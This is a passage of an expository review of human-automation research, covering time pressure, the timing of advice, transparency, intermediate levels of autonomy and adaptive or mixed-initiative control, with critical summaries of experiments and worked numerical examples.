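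People also did not depend more on the aid when they had less time. Rieger and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people working without the aid were more accurate than it was. But that comparison counts all errors equally. The aid caught 29 of every 30 weapons, many more than the hurried participants did. If missing a weapon does far more harm than opening a harmless bag, participants should have paid more attention to the aid's warnings.

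### Do people rely on machines more when they are rushed?

Some experiments have found that people rely more on automated aids under time pressure. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 result by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more often and did as well as the aid or better. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, time pressure made people depend more on an aid while looking for targets in a simulated drone task. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports greater reliance on automated face recognition.

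Under the approval formula, the same change in behaviour can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the aid is right. Suppose that people with plenty of time correct 60 per cent of wrong advice and wrongly reject 10 per cent of right advice, and that a deadline lowers these figures to 30 and 2 per cent. The deadline then raises accuracy from 88.5 to 94.6 per cent if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but lowers it from 81 to 77.6 per cent if the aid is right 70 per cent of the time.

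Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure*, ran two more luggage-screening experiments, with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds and aids of high or low reliability. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rieger and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the aid in the earlier studies because the time limits were much tighter.

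People may also have to decide whether to ask the machine for help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or call up a computer-generated plan that broke no rules but was usually not the best one. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

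The high-pressure version doubled the odds of using the computer more (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance didn't change significantly, but with data from only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The new orders also gave participants a second plan to make, so they might have used the computer more even with plenty of time.

Pressure can also stop people from using help. Several participants said afterwards that they had realised too late that they should have called up a plan after the new orders, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect. The best result under high pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved it by reassigning two missiles.

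### Faster processing or a better final answer

An aid can improve hurried decisions by helping people process information faster, or by raising the accuracy they would reach however long they looked. A test at a single time limit can't distinguish these effects. A time-accuracy function can, because it describes how performance improves as people get more time:

performance at time t = A(1 − e^(−(t − I)/R)) when t is greater than I, and 0 before that

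I is the time people need before they can do better than guess. R sets how quickly they improve after that (a smaller R is faster). A is the level they would reach with unlimited time. I + R is the processing time, by which point people have reached about 63 per cent of A.

The performance measure here is sensitivity, or how well people distinguish bags with a knife from bags without one. Guessing gives a sensitivity of 0. For someone who favours neither answer, a sensitivity of 2 means about 84 per cent correct and 3 means about 93 per cent. Suppose an unaided person has an I of 0.2 seconds, an R of 1 second and an A of 2.4. One aid halves R, and another raises A to 3.

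| Viewing time | No aid | Aid that halves R | Aid that raises A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| 1.2 seconds | 1.52 | 2.08 | 1.90 |
| 3.2 seconds | 2.28 | 2.39 | 2.85 |

At 1.2 seconds the two aids look about equally useful. With less time the aid that halves R is better, and with more time the aid that raises A is much better. Raising A can also save time without speeding up processing. Without an aid, a person needs 2.0 seconds to reach a sensitivity of 2, compared with 1.3 seconds with the aid that raises A.

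Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, used this method to compare a cue about where to look with advice on what to decide. The cue was a yellow circle around the area most likely to contain a knife, covering about a fifth of the image. It appeared on every bag, so it didn't imply that there was a knife. The advice was a coloured frame around the whole image, green for passing the bag and red for stopping it.

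Sixty people took part. Half had aids that were 90 per cent reliable and half had aids that were 60 per cent reliable, and the researcher told them which. Each person judged 200 bags with the cue, 200 with the advice and 200 without an aid. The image stayed on the screen for between 250 and 3,000 milliseconds, and people answered after it disappeared, with no time limit.

The estimated final level of sensitivity, A, was 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the 90 per cent advice and 2.98 with the 90 per cent cue. For people who favour neither answer, these levels correspond to about 88, 90 and 93 per cent correct. Only the difference between the cue and no aid had substantial statistical support. Liechty concludes that the cue is more useful than the advice, but the comparison between them was inconclusive.

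Neither aid changed the processing time. This is surprising for the circle cue, which should have reduced the area to search. One reason may be that half of the bags had no knife, and an empty circle didn't rule out a knife elsewhere in the bag. Liechty also suggests that people used both aids mainly to confirm their own judgement. To check the coloured frame, they might have had to search the whole bag, but with the circle they could start with a small part of it.

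People did about as well with the 60 per cent aids as they did unaided. Since half the bags contained a knife, this advice was only slightly better than a coin toss, so people had good reason to ignore it. The results for processing time and final level are less certain than the sample of 60 suggests, because the curve didn't fit the data of 14 participants.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

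A designer can also change when the advice appears. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023 preprint, 2024 conference paper) tested this with logic puzzles about sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so always accepting its advice would score an average of 0.70. The AI also gave a short reason that people could check against the rules.

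One group saw the advice together with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a fourth never got advice. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but people could continue after it reached zero.

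The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people accepted. In each cell of the table, the first figure is without timers and the second is with them.

| Arrangement | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
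| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, the three arrangements with advice didn't differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than people who answered first. They accepted more bad advice, but their average score was not significantly lower. At these rates, a person working for 20 minutes would earn about 22 points if they saw the advice first, 17 if they answered first and 14 without advice.

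That calculation favours showing the advice first only if a bad answer does no harm beyond the lost points. The increase in overreliance affected about 7 per cent of all puzzles, and many of those answers still earned half a point. A hospital might not accept giving an inferior or wrong medicine to an additional 7 per cent of its patients in return for shorter waits.

Swaroop and colleagues explain the overreliance by anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and then adjust it. A deadline leaves less time to adjust, so a hurried person stays closer to whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. Other results fit this explanation. In a study by Cao and colleagues that the paper describes, people who had less time to revise their first answer usually relied less on the AI. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its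 advice came after the person's own assessment.

The best order may also depend on the person and the puzzle. The researchers split people by how much they overrelied on the advice. On the hard puzzles in the timed mixture, those who overrelied more scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but overreliance in the first half of the session predicted overreliance in the second half, so a system might be able to identify people who need to answer first.

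In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked against the timers, they kept working quickly in the blocks without them. Removing the deadline for a difficult case may therefore not be enough to make people check carefully again.

### Explanations take time too

An explanation can help people find errors in a machine's advice, but they need time to read it. A system's transparency is how much it shows about the basis of its advice. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot recommended which armour to wear and was right 70 per cent of the time.

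With low transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and gave its recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had measured, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building. In data from 196 people, high transparency led to the best decisions, but people decided more slowly than with low or medium transparency.

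Gunmen were present half the time, so always following the robot would take an average of 8 seconds per building, and always wearing heavy armour would take 7. Someone who could read the images perfectly would need 5. The images could save at most 3 seconds per building compared with following the robot, so studying them for longer than that would save no time overall.

Akash and colleagues built a controller that chooses the level of transparency for each decision. It estimates the person's trust from whether they follow the robot, and their workload from how long they take. It then picks the level with the best expected result, weighing the time lost through wrong decisions against response time. With equal weights, which amount to minimising total time, it never showed the images. With 91 or 95 per cent of the weight on avoiding wrong decisions, it showed them when the person seemed very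 likely to trust the robot, and so might accept a wrong recommendation.

The researchers tested the controller on two groups, of 100 and 97 people. The quality and speed of people's decisions were both between those with constant low and constant high transparency. With the 91 per cent weight, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. The controller let a designer choose a balance between speed and correct decisions, but it did not improve both at once.

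Another approach is to let people choose how much of the system's reasoning they see. In two experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 and then 88 students decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission. The system's recommendation was right 80 per cent of the time. High transparency added graphs showing how the system had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered. Students could choose high transparency without penalty, but did so on only 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other.

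Students were no more accurate when they could choose the level of transparency than when it was fixed at low or high. In the first experiment, they chose high transparency more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions where an error would cost them more of their bonus. They may have misjudged when they needed the information. Choosing high transparency also didn't ensure that they would use the information to find errors.

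Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of their six experiments with this task and found that, on average, high transparency made people more accurate and sped up their correct decisions, whereas Akash and colleagues found a delay. The type of information may explain the difference. The graphs did some of the students' calculations for them, while the thermal images gave people more evidence to examine. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), which used the same kind of vehicle task, attributes participants' faster decisions to icons and graphics, and suggests that text may give people more to process.

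High transparency improved accuracy because people accepted right advice more often, but it did not help them reject wrong advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the system in general. The time measure included only correct decisions, so we can't tell whether people also accepted wrong advice faster.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people gathered information step by step to identify a hostile ship. They were more accurate with an aid and took fewer steps, averaging 15.9 compared with 20 without it. Explaining the aid's advice did not significantly change accuracy or the number of steps.

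Explanations written by a language model can slow people down without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown with and without explanations. People relied on the AI more when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase was on trials where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, although response times varied widely.

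## Is an intermediate level of autonomy best?

People overlook a machine's mistakes when it does almost everything for them, and they can fall behind when it does very little. An obvious compromise is to automate part of the work and leave people enough of it to keep them informed. Manzey and colleagues describe the theory that a medium degree of automation should bring the benefits of automation while preserving the awareness and skills people need after a breakdown.

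*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) is an early source of the theory. People are "out of the loop" when a machine controls a process directly and they only monitor it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot failed too, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control.

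Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and varied how much control people kept. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People who only read a recommended route don't have to consider the alternatives, as they would if they planned the route themselves. This is a good reason to leave people some control, but it doesn't show how much doing so reduces routine performance.

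### Different middle levels for different goals

Designers often automate everything a computer can do and leave people with the rest. Kaber and Endsley instead divided a task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They built their own ten-level scale from different ways of assigning these functions to the person, the computer or both.

Thirty students tested these levels in a simulation in which boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points when boxes reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions to test situation awareness.

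| Measure | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | Levels 2 and 3, where the computer helps mainly to carry out the person's plan | Lower by hand and where person and computer generate options together |
| Boxes overlooked | Levels 7 and 8, where the computer generates options alone or with the person | Level 1, by hand |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels where the person still handles boxes one at a time | Levels 3 and 8, where boxes queue in advance |
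| Understanding of priorities and progress | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the person doesn't have to select alone | All the others |

Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels improved performance, but no single level did so on every measure. Level 3 was among the best for the number of boxes dealt with and among the worst for recovery from failures. Level 8 kept the number of overlooked boxes low, but people recovered badly from its failures, probably because they were thinking about future boxes and not what was currently on the screen.

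The awareness results contradict the simple version of the theory. Students understood the task better under full automation (level 10) than when they did it by hand, apparently because they had more time to look at the screen. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper by the same two researchers, also reports that performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly, which is intermediate control in the most literal sense, than when either did so alone.

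These comparisons need caution. Thirty students completing four trials each provide an average of 12 trials per level, only half of which included failures.

### Approving what the machine has prepared

In later experiments, the middle level was often one at which the machine prepares an action and a person approves it. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested such a level in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, using four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, each at a different level of autonomy. Participants had to label the soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose the route with no enemies. The drones overlooked two soldiers in each mission and, when they did the labelling, mislabelled two more.

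Forty-nine people completed the experiment, and the analysis included 41 of them.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's part | Labels every soldier | Sees a suggestion, then selects a label | Confirms or changes a preselected label | May change a label after the drone has confirmed it |
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
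| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Consent and veto led to significantly better identification, less stress and a lower workload than manual work or advice. Consent did better than advice even though in both cases the drone proposed a label and the person had to confirm one. The main difference was that with consent, the person didn't have to select the label in a menu. This would matter little for one decision, but the participants had to label a new soldier about every 12 seconds while watching four video feeds. The advice was also worded as what the drone "thinks" the soldier is, which may have led people to second-guess it.

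Consent was not significantly better than veto on identification, stress or workload, although Rebensky and colleagues call it the "sweet spot". The difference in accuracy was about one soldier in seven missions. Their case for consent depends more on errors. With veto, participants left more wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the soldiers that the drones had overlooked. This pattern fits automation bias, but the researchers report no significance tests for it, and there were too few route errors to distinguish the levels. They also excluded six people who had extreme trust scores or took an unusual number of pictures manually, a sign of distrust, so the results may not reflect how the most trusting or suspicious users behave.

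The experiment also didn't include a drone that acted without reporting to anyone. Consent and veto were its two most automated conditions, so the results fit the idea that more automation is generally better almost as well as the idea that an intermediate level is best.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found a different advantage of requiring human approval. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while following a flight path, correcting abnormal lights and gauges, and attacking ground targets. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon, but pilots still had to watch because Hancock asked them afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly.

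Pilots responded to abnormal lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. Hancock thinks they were faster with partial automation because it let them look away from the targets. No weapon would fire without their consent, so they could check the gauges at the edge of the display and then look back. The fully automated system might fire at any moment, so pilots who felt responsible for it kept watching the centre of the screen.

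Partial automation was not better overall. Pilots followed the flight path more accurately with full automation, and monitoring times with either kind of automation did not differ significantly from those with manual work. The study had only 12 pilots, and both differences between partial and full automation were barely statistically significant. Hancock notes that there is no obvious way to weigh half a second on the gauges against a small error in the flight path. The results also don't show how long targets waited for the pilot's consent, and this delay is the main drawback of a level 5 system.

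Hancock nevertheless recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release. There are good reasons for this that a simulator can't measure, such as responsibility for a death, but the performance results alone only weakly support it.

### Capable machines that are hard to work with

More autonomy can also make a machine less useful to its partner, even if it never makes a mistake. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 students each work with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The agent carried out its tasks perfectly and remembered everything it had seen. But neither partner could see the other or any blocks outside their current room, and the agent reported only after finishing a task.

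At the lowest level of autonomy, students directed each of the agent's basic actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these into single commands. At the third, students could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a particular colour, and it decided where to search. At the fourth, they told it once to achieve the goal, and it made every decision from then on.

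As the agent's autonomy rose, students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding, but they found it harder to tell what it was doing and would do next. At the highest level, both partners sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. The agent also blocked the student's way into a room much more often. Students misplaced ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at the highest level.

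Fifteen of the 24 students thought the team had performed best at the third level, and only four chose the fourth and highest. Average completion times also rose at the highest level, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that the highest level was not the fastest for 83 per cent of students. With four levels, however, chance alone would give 75 per cent. The experiment provides good evidence that coordination was worse at the highest level, but not that this made the team slower.

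The agent's idle time fell sharply as autonomy rose, but it did about the same amount of work. A designer who measured only idle time would have thought the highest level of autonomy was the most efficient.

Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, assessed the quality of a person's decisions separately from the team's result. Twenty-five experienced video-game players collected treasure in a virtual city while avoiding adversaries. Three flying robots searched the city and marked possible adversaries on the player's map for three seconds. The players completed ten five-minute trials under four levels of robot autonomy and without robots.

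| Condition | How the player directed the robots | Test of score against no robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint control | Drew a path for each robot | No clear difference (P = 0.842) |
| User coverage | Shaded areas to search, which the robots divided among themselves | No clear difference (P = 0.783) |
| Shared coverage | Shaded areas, which the robots combined equally with their own choices | Higher score (P = 0.031) |
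| Full autonomy | Gave no directions | No clear difference (P = 0.972) |

Redirecting all three robots took 12 actions with waypoint control, because each robot needed its own path. With user coverage, it took three actions regardless of the number of robots. Players gave even fewer commands under shared coverage, because the robots could identify some useful search locations without help.

The researchers used the time between heartbeats as a measure of spare mental capacity, because the heart tends to beat faster when mental work increases. The interval increased with autonomy. It isn't a pure measure of mental work, however, because drawing paths on a tablet also takes physical effort.

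To assess decisions, the researchers built a program that calculated the expected score for each direction the player could take at a junction, looking six junctions ahead. Regret is the difference in expected score between the best direction and the one the player chose. Players had less regret as autonomy increased, both in minor decisions and in high-impact ones, where a wrong turn would probably lose between one and two points. Players therefore decided well under full autonomy, but they scored no better than without robots.

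This is possible because regret takes the player's information as given. A player who turns into a street that looks clear has made a good decision, even if an adversary is waiting in a part of it that no robot has searched. The expected result has two parts:

expected score = best expected score with the available information − regret

Suppose perfect decisions would earn 10 points if the robots searched the most useful streets and 8.5 if they searched less useful ones. A player who directs every robot gets the better information but loses 3 points to errors made while busy with the tablet, and scores 7. A player who leaves the robots alone loses only 1.5 points to errors and also scores 7. If a few rough directions raised the possible score to 9.5 and the player still lost only 1.5 points to errors, the player would score 8.

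These numbers are only an illustration, but they match the researchers' explanation. The fully autonomous robots could predict what the player could see, but not where the player planned to go. Under shared coverage, players could tell the robots this without managing their every movement.

The evidence that shared coverage improved the score is weaker than the evidence on regret. Schlafly and colleagues compared each of four levels of autonomy with having no robots, and do not describe a correction for multiple comparisons. If the robots made no difference at any level, four independent tests would give at least one P value of 0.031 or lower about 12 per cent of the time. They also report an overall effect of autonomy on the score, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The players were all aged 18 to 32 with at least 1,000 hours of gaming experience, and other people might find the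 tablet more distracting.

### When can a middle level be the best choice?

Many researchers doubt that any one level is best for all purposes. Wickens and colleagues argue that, because of the lumberjack effect, designers must decide how much routine performance to give up for better performance when the automation fails. The best choice then depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does.

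A middle level can still be the best choice, but only under certain conditions. Suppose that a person and a machine would get these scores at three levels of automation:

| Level | While the automation works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 75 |
| Middle | 88 | 65 |
| High | 92 | 40 |

If the automation fails in a share p of cases, the average score is

average score = (1 − p) × routine score + p × failure score

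High automation gives the best average if failures occur in less than about 14 per cent of cases. The middle level is best between 14 and 44 per cent, and low automation is best above that.

If the middle level instead scores only 50 when the automation fails, it is never the best choice. High automation is best if failures occur in less than about 26 per cent of cases, and low automation is best above that. The middle level still provides two-thirds of the routine benefit of high automation (8 points out of 12), but it now brings more than two-thirds of the loss in failures (25 points out of 35). A middle level can be best at some failure rate only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the loss.

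A middle level can be justified even if failures are rare, as long as they are harmful enough. If the automation fails in 1 per cent of cases, the middle level has to avoid almost 400 points of harm per failure to make up for being 4 points worse in routine work. Avoiding that much harm may be realistic for an aircraft, but not for a program that sorts email.

Testing whether an intermediate level is best requires measuring the size of the benefits and losses at three or more levels. The best-known meta-analysis can't provide those measurements because it used only the rank order of conditions, not the size of the differences between them. Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether its ranking method supports conclusions about the effects of automation. The drone experiment comes closer to the test needed. Moving from advice to consent improved identification by 4 percentage points, while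 moving from consent to veto brought no further gain and apparently more uncorrected errors. If that difference in errors is real, consent was the better choice in that task.

The argument for a middle level also assumes that more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off with licensed nuclear operators, although the procedure system in their study never failed. Without this trade-off, there would be no reason to stop at a middle level.

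Since the 1995 experiment, Endsley has emphasised a different problem. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less aware and less able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. In the formula, an improvement that reduces p may also reduce the failure score. A designer who measures how well people handle the failures of an unreliable prototype may therefore overestimate how well they will handle the rare failures of the finished product.

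### Different arrangements with the same name

"Intermediate" refers to very different arrangements in these experiments. The table shows the ones that the researchers favoured or that did best on their main measure.

| Experiment | Person's part | Does the machine wait for the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock | Approves each weapon release | Yes, before every release |
| Rebensky and colleagues | Confirms or changes each label | Yes, before each label counts as solved |
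| Johnson and colleagues | Chooses which colour the agent should find or deliver | Yes, between tasks |
| Schlafly and colleagues | Marks areas to search whenever they like | No |

For the relief truck, the operator would approve each detour under the first two arrangements. Under Johnson's third level, the operator would choose the next delivery and let the truck find its own way. Under shared coverage, the operator would mark important streets on a map while the truck kept moving and gave those marks the same weight as its own plans. These arrangements would cause different delays, and different things would go wrong if the operator stopped paying attention.

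The same level number also means different things on different scales. At level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine acts if the person approves. At level 5 on Kaber and Endsley's, the person and the computer generate options together, the person selects one and the computer carries it out. The "veto" condition in the drone experiment is closer to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale than to level 6, because the drone confirmed its label immediately and the person could only change it afterwards.

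An intermediate level of autonomy doesn't guarantee better results. Advice was an intermediate level in the drone experiment, but it improved neither accuracy nor workload. User coverage was an intermediate level in the virtual city, and it didn't raise the score. A recommendation that people still have to check and enter by hand may save them little time or effort.

In the more successful arrangements, the machine took over repetitive work, such as finding targets, filling in labels or planning each robot's path. People could contribute what the machine didn't know without much effort, by correcting a label, naming a colour or shading part of a map. In Hancock's simulator and at Johnson's third level, people could also predict when the machine would act, so they did not have to watch it all the time.

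A highly autonomous machine could have some of these features too. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out messages about which block the agent was carrying or which room it was heading for. With those messages, students might have avoided many of the collisions and duplicated trips at the highest level of autonomy without taking back any of the agent's decisions.

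## Who should change the level of autonomy during a task?

The experiments on intermediate levels mostly set the level of autonomy before each trial and kept it fixed. In real work, the best level can change within minutes. The relief truck can drive itself along an open road, but its operator has to take over when dust blinds its sensors. When a hospital calls on the radio, the truck needs to drive itself so that the operator can answer. Someone or something has to notice these moments and change the level.

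The person changes the level of autonomy in adaptable automation, and the machine changes it in adaptive automation. In a mixed-initiative system, either may change it, and each can reverse the other's choice. All three are forms of adjustable autonomy, but they tend to fail in different ways.

| | Person switches (adaptable) | Machine switches (adaptive) | Either switches (mixed-initiative) |
|---|---|---|---|
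| Trigger | The person's judgement | An event, or a measurement of the person or the task | Whichever comes first |
| Time before a switch | Until the person notices and has a hand free | Until the measurement is clear, which can take seconds or minutes | The shorter of the two |
| Added work | Watching for the right moment | Keeping track of what the machine has changed | Both, plus undoing unwanted switches |
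| Typical error | Switching too late, or out of habit | Switching too late, or when the person doesn't expect it | Switching too often, or against the other's intention |

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the choice between letting the person or the machine change the level of autonomy as a trade-off between workload and predictability. Making the change themselves gives people one more thing to do, often when they are already overloaded, but they may be surprised if the machine does it.

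The machine also needs a trigger for changing the level of autonomy. It can respond to an event, for example by turning on all of an aircraft's defences when an attack run begins, but designers have to foresee the event, and the trigger doesn't depend on how well the pilot is coping. Measuring the pilot's performance does show this, but takes from tens of seconds to many minutes. Heart rate and other bodily signals respond faster, though in 2007 nobody had shown that they worked reliably in rough field conditions.

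### When the machine decides to help

Help that comes only when people need it can be better than constant help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used an aid for planning aircraft descents. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the aid came on in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic.

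*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) compared fixed and adaptive help more directly. Sixteen young adults each completed twelve five-minute missions, supervising an uninhabited aircraft and a ground vehicle. They identified targets that the aircraft found, gave the ground vehicle instructions when it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which tested their situation awareness.

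In some missions, people worked without help. In others, an aid took over target identification halfway through, regardless of how the person performed. In the adaptive missions, the aid took over halfway through only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The table shows results for the second half of the missions, except for the workload ratings, which cover whole missions.

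| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive aid did significantly better than the fixed one on every measure here except the questions. But nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions people got the same aid at the same moment as in the fixed condition. Timing therefore can't explain a 15-point difference in the map changes they noticed. This makes it hard to believe Parasuraman and colleagues' explanation, that the adaptive aid was sensitive to individual need, and they offer no other. The experiment is weak evidence that adapting the aid helped, though it is good evidence that the aid itself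 did.

The aid also never switched off once it was on, so the experiment didn't test repeated switching. A 2013 experiment did, and it also tested which function a machine should take over. Sixty undergraduates steered a simulated ground robot along a route, watched its video for armed enemies and monitored a map for changes. The map task alternated between easy and demanding every six minutes. Half of the students had an aid that played a sound when the map changed, and the others had an aid that steered the robot.

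Students with the sound noticed and correctly classified 55 per cent of the map changes, compared with 42 per cent for those with the steering aid. Steering was not the difficult part of the task. The sound helped because the students' eyes were already busy with the video and the map. However, students with the sound reported more effort and time pressure, perhaps because it made them aware of changes they would otherwise have missed.

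Each student used two versions of their aid. One stayed on throughout, and the other switched on and off with the difficulty of the map task, after a delay of three minutes. Students with the sound did worse on the map task when the aid switched on and off (50 per cent) than when it stayed on (60 per cent). Students with either aid were slightly better at spotting enemies when it switched on and off. Heart measurements suggested that switching lowered the workload of students with the sound and raised it for those with the steering aid. Adapting the wrong kind of help to the difficulty of a task may therefore be worse than leaving it on.

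The delay limits what this experiment can show about adaptive automation. If the task changes every P minutes and the machine takes L minutes to respond, its setting is out of date for L/P of the time. Here the task changed every six minutes and the machine took three to respond, so its setting was out of date half the time. The researchers chose a long delay partly because a machine that reacts to every brief change can disrupt people's work. With a delay of 20 seconds, the setting would have been out of date less than 6 per cent of the time.

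### How a mixed-initiative robot decides to switch

Letting either the operator or the software change the level of autonomy should shorten the delay. Suppose the truck is stuck, and the operator would take 20 seconds on average to notice while the software would take 10. If each one's chance of noticing stays constant over time and doesn't depend on the other, the first to notice takes 6.7 seconds on average. But the unnecessary switches also add up. If the operator makes one an hour and the software makes four, the total is five an hour, not counting switches that undo the other's changes.

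Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a controller of this kind for a small wheeled robot. The robot has two modes. In one, the operator drives it with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicks on a destination and the robot drives itself there. The operator can change the mode with a button, and the controller can change it by the following steps:

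1. A route planner uses a map, the robot's position and its destination to calculate how fast the robot should be moving. It ignores any obstacle that isn't on the map, so this is the ideal speed.
2. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed from the ideal speed to get the current error, e.
3. It combines this with earlier errors, so that a brief pause has little effect. The new average is E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1).
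4. It classifies the average error as small, medium or large, and checks whether the robot is reversing.
5. If the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, the controller switches to the other mode. It tells the operator with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen.
6. It restarts the average, and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds.

The rule about reversing exists because a robot backing out of a corner makes no progress towards its destination, even though its operator is already dealing with the problem. If the same error arose because the robot was standing still while its operator was busy, switching to self-driving would help.

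The researchers set the controller's sensitivity by replaying recordings of people who had done all the switching themselves. They chose the weight of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second because these most closely reproduced the moments when people had switched. If the robot stops completely, the error is 0.1 metres per second, and the average passes the threshold after 20 updates. A weight of 0.12 would cut this to 10 updates but make the controller more likely to react to noise. An early version that relied on the threshold alone switched so often in a pilot test that the researchers replaced it. The final version uses fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly medium and partly large.

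### Two tests of the robot controller

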